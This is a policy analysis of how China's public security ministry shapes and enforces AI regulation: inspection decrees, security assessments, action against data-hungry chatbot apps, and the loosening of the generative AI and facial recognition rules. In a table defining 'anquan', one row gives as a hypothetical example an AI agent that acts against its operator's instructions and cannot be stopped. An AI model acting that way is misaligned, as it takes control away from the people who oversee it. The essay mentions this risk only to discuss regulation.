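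ChinaTechNews reports that city police may carry out "algorithm auditing" remotely, but the draft does not mention this. The draft allows vulnerability probing and penetration testing, which look for ways to break into a system, and the MPS's announcement lists the same two methods for the final version. The ChinaTechNews report is therefore weak evidence that the police can audit how a model works. They could still learn a good deal about a model on site, where the draft lets them copy any information related to the inspection.

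Decree 151 already included the eleventh point, a check on technical support for investigations. This check lets inspectors verify in advance that a company can meet its duty under Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, for example by asking who at the company answers police requests. The Data Security Law adds a penalty for companies that refuse to hand over data to the police, and the Beijing police list this penalty among their powers.

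### Remote tests and visits

Under the draft, the police may patrol public information online and scan systems for known weaknesses, as long as their methods cause no harm. They must follow up on any risk they find, for instance with a visit. Penetration testing is more intrusive because testers try to break into the system, and only police at the city level or above may do it remotely. They must tell the company the time and scope beforehand, and they may not disrupt its systems or target critical information infrastructure.

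At least two officers must take part in a visit and show their police cards and an inspection notice. They can enter offices and computer rooms, question managers, copy relevant information and check whether the security measures work. Decree 151 already allowed all of this, and the draft added on-site vulnerability and penetration tests. The police can hire outside security firms to help, but must vet the staff who carry out these tests. The police may use what they obtain only to protect cyberspace security.

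Both Decree 151 and the draft call for priority inspections of services less than a year old, which would include many AI start-ups. Priority also goes to companies that have had a security incident or a criminal case in the previous two years, or a penalty for neglecting their security duties. The draft also provides for a yearly visit to operators at MLPS grade three or above.

If the police find a risk but no offence, they can send the company a warning letter or press it to fix the problem. They can penalise companies that break the laws on networks, data or personal information.

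### The security assessment before launch

Some services must also assess their own security before they open to the public. The CAC and MPS jointly issued provisions in November 2018 that require this of services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", the same category of services that must register their algorithms with the CAC. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply the requirement to chatbots in this category.

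The company examines how it verifies users' identities, keeps logs, handles illegal information and protects personal data, among other things. It must also describe how it would help the police and state security agencies with investigations. It then submits the report through a national online platform to the CAC's local office and the police, at city level or above. Each reviews the report within its own duties and can follow up with an on-site check.

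The police thus receive these reports directly, whereas assessments of human-like AI go to the cyberspace office first.

A company must submit a new report before it adds a feature that gives its service these properties or capabilities. It must also submit one after a large rise in users, or after its controls fail to stop harmful information from spreading. The CAC or the police can also order an assessment.

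### Action against AI apps

Both the police and the CAC have acted against AI apps that collect too much personal data. In May 2025, according to press reports, a cybersecurity notification centre linked to the MPS named 35 apps for unlawful data collection. They included two of China's best-known chatbots, Zhipu Qingyan and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The centre found that Zhipu Qingyan collected more information than users had authorised and that Kimi collected information unrelated to its functions.

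Jin describes a similar case that the CAC's side handled. A Beijing company's app recorded which other apps users installed or removed, even when they were not using any of its features. It also asked for unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded pictures for AI avatars. The cyberspace authorities ordered the company to correct this, warned it and fined it under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

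These cases involve excessive collection rather than weak protection of data already collected. They show that the agencies' work on personal data overlaps even when nobody has broken into a system.

### A registered chatbot with an exposed database

Suppose a company has registered its chatbot's algorithm with the CAC, but an engineer leaves the user database open to the internet without a password. Anyone who finds the address can read millions of conversations. The registration does not protect the company, because it records the algorithm and does not certify the database's security.

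The company must close the gap immediately, tell its users and report the leak under Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law. Under the CAC's reporting rules, the operator must also submit a summary of the incident within 30 days of its end, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. The summary must cover the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what the operator has corrected.

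The police can investigate whether the company met its MLPS duties and penalise it under Article 61. The Beijing police also list powers under the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law to punish failures to protect data. The CAC can act under the same laws, and MIIT may be involved if the company provides telecommunications services. If someone copied and sold the database, only the police could detain that person.

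Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says these regulators have overlapping powers and that the CAC usually takes a "soft" approach, with informal inquiries, private talks, on-site inspections and orders to correct problems. The company might therefore hear from the CAC first and still face a police penalty. China's law on administrative penalties does not prevent two agencies from investigating the same violation, but it forbids fining the company twice for it. Where several laws apply, the highest fine applies.

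Decree 176 reduces the risk of separate visits by requiring the police to tell the CAC before they arrive. ChinaTechNews also reports that, for systems at MLPS grade three or above, the police will reuse other ministries' inspection results from the same calendar year. The MPS's announcement does not include this. Even if the report is correct, the police would learn little about how the database became exposed from an inspection done before the leak.

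The decree cannot bind the CAC, which organises its own inspections. Shanghai's cyberspace office sought a contractor to inspect the network security of about 30 organisations by 15 October 2026, including how they protect personal information. The State Council's regulations on network data security rank above the decree and require all regulators to avoid unnecessary and overlapping inspections. But if both the CAC and the police want to examine the exposed database, they still have to agree on who goes first.

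## Does police involvement make the rules security-first?

The police sign the AI rules, inspect the companies that build AI and detain people who misuse it. Rules are security-first if they protect state and public security before other aims when these conflict. The Chinese word translated as "security" has a wider meaning than the English one, and the claim that the MPS makes the rules security-first is stronger for some parts of that meaning than for others.

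### The meanings of *anquan*

The word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security" depending on the context, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. For example, companies that register an algorithm with the CAC must complete an *anquan* self-assessment, which a translator could call a security or a safety assessment. In AI policy, the word covers at least four things.

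| Sense of *anquan* | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Political control of content | A chatbot repeats banned political claims |
| Public order | A fake video of a flood causes panic, or a cloned voice helps a fraudster |
| Protection of networks | An intruder copies a chatbot's user database |
| Safety of AI systems themselves | An AI agent acts against its operator's instructions and the operator cannot stop it |

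Official documents often group different kinds of security together. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) quotes a framework on the risks of AI-generated content from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. One sentence in the framework lists threats to citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security".

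The MPS's statements on AI, such as its explanation of the cybercrime bill and Jiang Guoli's remarks in July, are mainly about public order and networks. Its draft inspection rules also touch on content and "algorithm security", but they do not require inspectors to test whether a model behaves dangerously.

### The argument about the police

The case for police influence has three premises:

1. The MPS's mission is to protect political security and control crime.
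2. The MPS signs and enforces the AI rules.
3. The rules contain what the police want, such as real-name registration, stored logs and help for investigators.

The conclusion is that the MPS gives the rules their security-first character.

The first premise is clearly right about crime. The ministry's publicity about AI is weaker evidence of a political mission, since most of the rumour cases it published in November involved people seeking followers or sales. But Chinese police do suppress political and labour organising. Sheehan writes that they often detained the leaders of food-delivery drivers' strikes in the years before the algorithm rules.

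The second premise is also true, although MIIT signed the same six joint texts on algorithms, AI and data. But only the CAC and the MPS issued the 2025 facial recognition measures.

The third premise describes the rules accurately but does not show that the police added the security duties. The deep synthesis rules require users to register under their real names. But most of the security duties in the algorithm rules were already there when the CAC was the only author. Article 1 of its August 2021 draft, in DigiChina's translation, placed national security and the public interest ahead of users' rights and the healthy development of internet services. Article 7 required systems for user registration, content review, security assessment and incident response. The draft also included duties to assist inspectors and keep logs, and the logging duty became vaguer after the MPS joined.

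The Cybersecurity Law already required companies to keep logs and give the police technical support. The MPS was not among that law's principal drafters, but it may still have pressed for these duties while the legislature was preparing it. In that case, the ministry's influence on AI companies comes from the Cybersecurity Law, and its signature on the AI rules added little.

### Why the party wanted rules on algorithms

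In his 2023 paper, Sheehan identifies three main goals behind China's AI regulations. The first is to make the technology serve the Communist Party's agenda, especially controlling information and thereby maintaining political and social stability. The second is to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China. The third is to help China become the global leader in AI. He treats leadership in AI governance as a minor bonus.

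He traces the concern with information to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories by each user's interests. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to instil values in its users. The party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a rebuttal within days and a series of attacks on recommendation algorithms the following year. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. The party's Central Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020.

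Party newspapers, the CAC and the broadcasting regulator are the main actors in this history. The police do not appear in it, so the political side of the algorithm rules probably did not depend on them. The CAC first regulated online content and later expanded into cybersecurity and data.

The protections for delivery workers reflect Sheehan's second goal. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of how delivery algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights and ride against traffic. It caused a public outcry, and advisers who helped draft the algorithm rules told Sheehan that it had led to the clause on workers' rights. The CAC's solo draft already contained that clause. An engineering manager at one delivery platform later told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. While the state was writing these protections into a rule, its police were detaining drivers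 who organised strikes, which the rule alone does not show.

An agency that co-signs a rule can influence its content, and Sheehan agrees with Webster that SAMR was probably responsible for the competition clause. The closest equivalent for the MPS is the duty to prevent fraud. If the police did add that duty, they strengthened public order rather than political control.

### The loosening of the 2023 generative AI rules

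The rules on generative AI became looser between the CAC's draft of April 2023 and the joint version that the MPS signed in July. If police involvement made rules security-first, the joint version should have been at least as strict as the draft.

According to Zou and Zhang, the CAC's April draft was not limited to services for the public, while the final version exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The draft would also have required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content, a deadline the final version drops. Providers would have had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which Sheehan considered a potentially impossible standard for models trained on millions of websites. The final July text instead calls for effective measures to improve the quality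 of the data, including its accuracy.

The official purpose changed too. Zou and Zhang find that policy statements on the measures consistently put "development" before "security", and that the final text emphasizes development more than the draft did. Article 1 cites the law on promoting scientific and technological progress as part of the measures' legal basis. Zou and Zhang also quote the legal scholar Wang Liming, who thinks China's greatest danger is falling behind technologically. Word order is weak evidence of priorities in a Chinese legal text, but the exemption for research and internal business use has practical consequences.

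Control of public content remained strict. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of the content their models generate, which Zou and Zhang describe as a first in Chinese regulation. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the incident to regulators. The rules put content security first for public chatbots but leave more room for development in laboratories and factories.

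The MPS may have wanted stricter rules than those in the text it signed and lost the argument, or it may have had little interest in the parts that the agencies relaxed. The second explanation seems more likely, because people rarely use a factory's internal model to spread rumours or commit fraud. Neither explanation supports the claim that the police pushed the rules towards security.

### Enforcement as a source of influence

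A defender of the claim could reply that enforcement shapes a rule as much as drafting does. For example, a start-up told to keep network records "according to law" learns what this means in practice when an officer asks for them. Since October 2026 the MPS has had its own inspection decree, Decree 176. Under the ministry's draft of the decree, inspectors would check logs, user registration and support for investigations, the same priorities as in the third premise.

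This reply is persuasive for network security, where the police run the grading scheme and certify companies' filings, but less so for political content. Sheehan explained in his 2026 guide to the bureaucracy that the CAC set up the mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing of AI models. A company therefore has to satisfy the CAC about its chatbot's answers before launch. The police could later test the chatbot's filter, but the company would have built it to the CAC's requirements.

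Local enforcement may also be less strict than the written rules. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute the common view that Chinese AI governance is top-down command and control. They studied corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of firms such as Baidu and Huawei, and found that local governments often steer companies with subsidies and relax or delay enforcement to attract them. Wuhan, for example, authorised Baidu's driverless taxis in 2022 although China had no national legislation on liability for autonomous vehicles, and Baidu had more than 400 of the taxis there by 2024.

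Companies also help to write the rules. Baidu's chief executive used his seat on a national advisory body to lobby for policies that favour self-driving cars, and the facial recognition company SenseTime represents its part of the industry in setting national AI standards. Zou and Zhang describe how companies, academics and journalists influence the regulators.

These findings count against the idea that security agencies dictate AI policy, but they are less informative about the police. Cheng and Lim's examples of lenient enforcement involve taxis and delivery drones, where local leaders stand to gain investment and little political speech is involved. A city that tolerates an untested taxi service may still act quickly against a chatbot that discusses banned subjects. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence.

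### The police as users of facial recognition

The MPS both regulates AI and uses it widely, so the joint measures on facial recognition are a good test of how it treats its own interests. The measures, translated in CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), took effect on 1 June 2025. Anyone who uses the technology must have a specific purpose and sufficient need. They must generally inform people, store facial data on the device that collected it and assess the effects on privacy in advance. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file with the provincial cyberspace office.

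The measures have no separate article on police use. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a typical example of a use the measures cover is a camera system that compares faces with a police database of fugitives.

| Requirement | Effect on the police system |
|---|---|
| Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security, with clear signs (Art. 13) | Searching for fugitives would probably qualify; the police must put up signs |
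| People must receive notice of how their data will be used (Art. 5) | Applies unless another law or regulation waives it |
| Consent | The personal information law does not require separate consent if the police use the images only for public security |
| Facial data must stay on the device (Art. 8) | Applies unless another law or regulation provides otherwise |
| Privacy assessment and filing at 100,000 faces (Arts. 9 and 15) | No exemption for the police |
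| Supervision (Art. 16) | By the CAC, the police themselves and other departments responsible for personal data |

The police are therefore not wholly exempt. But the requirements that would most obstruct a search for fugitives either yield to other laws or do not apply, and the police are among the agencies that supervise their own compliance. The measures create no new penalties and leave violations to existing law. They restrict property managers more in practice, because a manager who wants residents to enter by face scan must give anyone who refuses another convenient way in.

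Mendoza (2023), in *China wants to limit facial recognition use, with exceptions*, similarly wrote that the CAC's August 2023 draft aimed to limit private use while leaving use for national security wide open. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing’s digital rule* also places the final measures within a wider consolidation of state control over the internet. Article 11 fits this reading, since it encourages organisations to verify identities through state databases so that they store fewer faces themselves. This could protect people from careless companies while making the state's own systems more central.

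The facial recognition rules became looser after the MPS joined, as Trivium China's *CAC finalizes releases facial recognition regulations* (2025) also noted. According to Baker McKenzie, the CAC's draft would have required organisations to file once they stored 10,000 faces and to prefer other methods of identification where these worked equally well. The final version raises the threshold to 100,000 and only forbids making a face scan the sole option in such cases. The agencies also removed a requirement that public-facing systems meet at least grade three of the MLPS, the police's network security scheme. A ministry that always pushed for more security duties would probably not have agreed to remove it.

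The agencies also dropped a privacy safeguard from the final measures. Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology* reported that the draft barred using facial recognition to analyse ethnicity, religious beliefs or health without consent. The ban had exceptions for emergencies, national security and public safety, so it would have constrained the police very little. Looser rules thus helped business but did not necessarily give the people being filmed more freedom.

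Police cameras are also subject to a regulation on public security video systems, which ranks above the measures. The State Council published it in February 2025, and it took effect that April. Sixth Tone reported that the MPS had released an updated draft after years of delay. Backer (2025) describes the regulation's aim as balancing public security with privacy and notes that it covers only video, with no rules on where to place audio surveillance. The ministry therefore helped write the rules for cameras that its own forces use, and had an interest as both regulator and user.

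The facial recognition measures are the best evidence that police involvement matters. They mainly restrict private users and leave the police room to operate. This supports a narrower claim than the original argument, because it does not show that the MPS makes AI companies put security before commercial aims.

### The NDRC and the safety of AI systems

The economic planners at the NDRC have gained influence since 2023. Sheehan links the commission's coordinating role to ChatGPT, which exposed an alarming gap with the United States and led leaders to reconsider how to balance controlling technology companies with encouraging them. He notes that the NDRC has since been the second-listed signatory on key regulations. This is true of the rules on generative AI and human-like AI, but the NDRC did not sign the measures on labelling or facial recognition, or the 2026 data rule, all of which the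 MPS signed. The NDRC's rise is good evidence that development now carries more weight, but the commission has not displaced the police.

The CAC has also broadened its idea of *anquan*. It focused on content security for most of the past five years, but Sheehan finds that in about the last two years it has turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity body that also works under the CAC, published a second version of an AI safety framework that pays significant attention to extreme risks such as loss of human control. TC260 is now using the framework to plan new technical standards, many of them through a new working group on AI safety and security.

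This work concerns the safety of AI systems themselves, which police inspections of logs and passwords would barely address. A framework is weaker than a binding rule, and its effect will depend on how regulators use the resulting standards. Still, the main initiative on this kind of safety has come from bodies under the CAC, with no visible police involvement.

### The Ministry of State Security

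The security agencies also have different concerns. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called in a CAC magazine for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warning that "hostile forces" use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. He also warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect sensitive data, and that some Chinese users leak such data by entering it into foreign AI products. He called for an AI security supervision platform, stronger security reviews and faster legislation.

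The MPS shares his concern about cyberattacks and false information, but its recent statements on AI deal far more with fraudsters and people chasing online traffic than with foreign spies. This difference in emphasis follows from the two ministries' jobs and does not show a disagreement over policy.

Chen does not treat security as the only aim either. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he summarises Xi's policy as making innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He also complains that foreign restrictions on technology have hindered innovation. His article puts political security at the centre of AI policy more openly than the MPS's recent statements on AI do, but his ministry has signed none of the joint AI rules.
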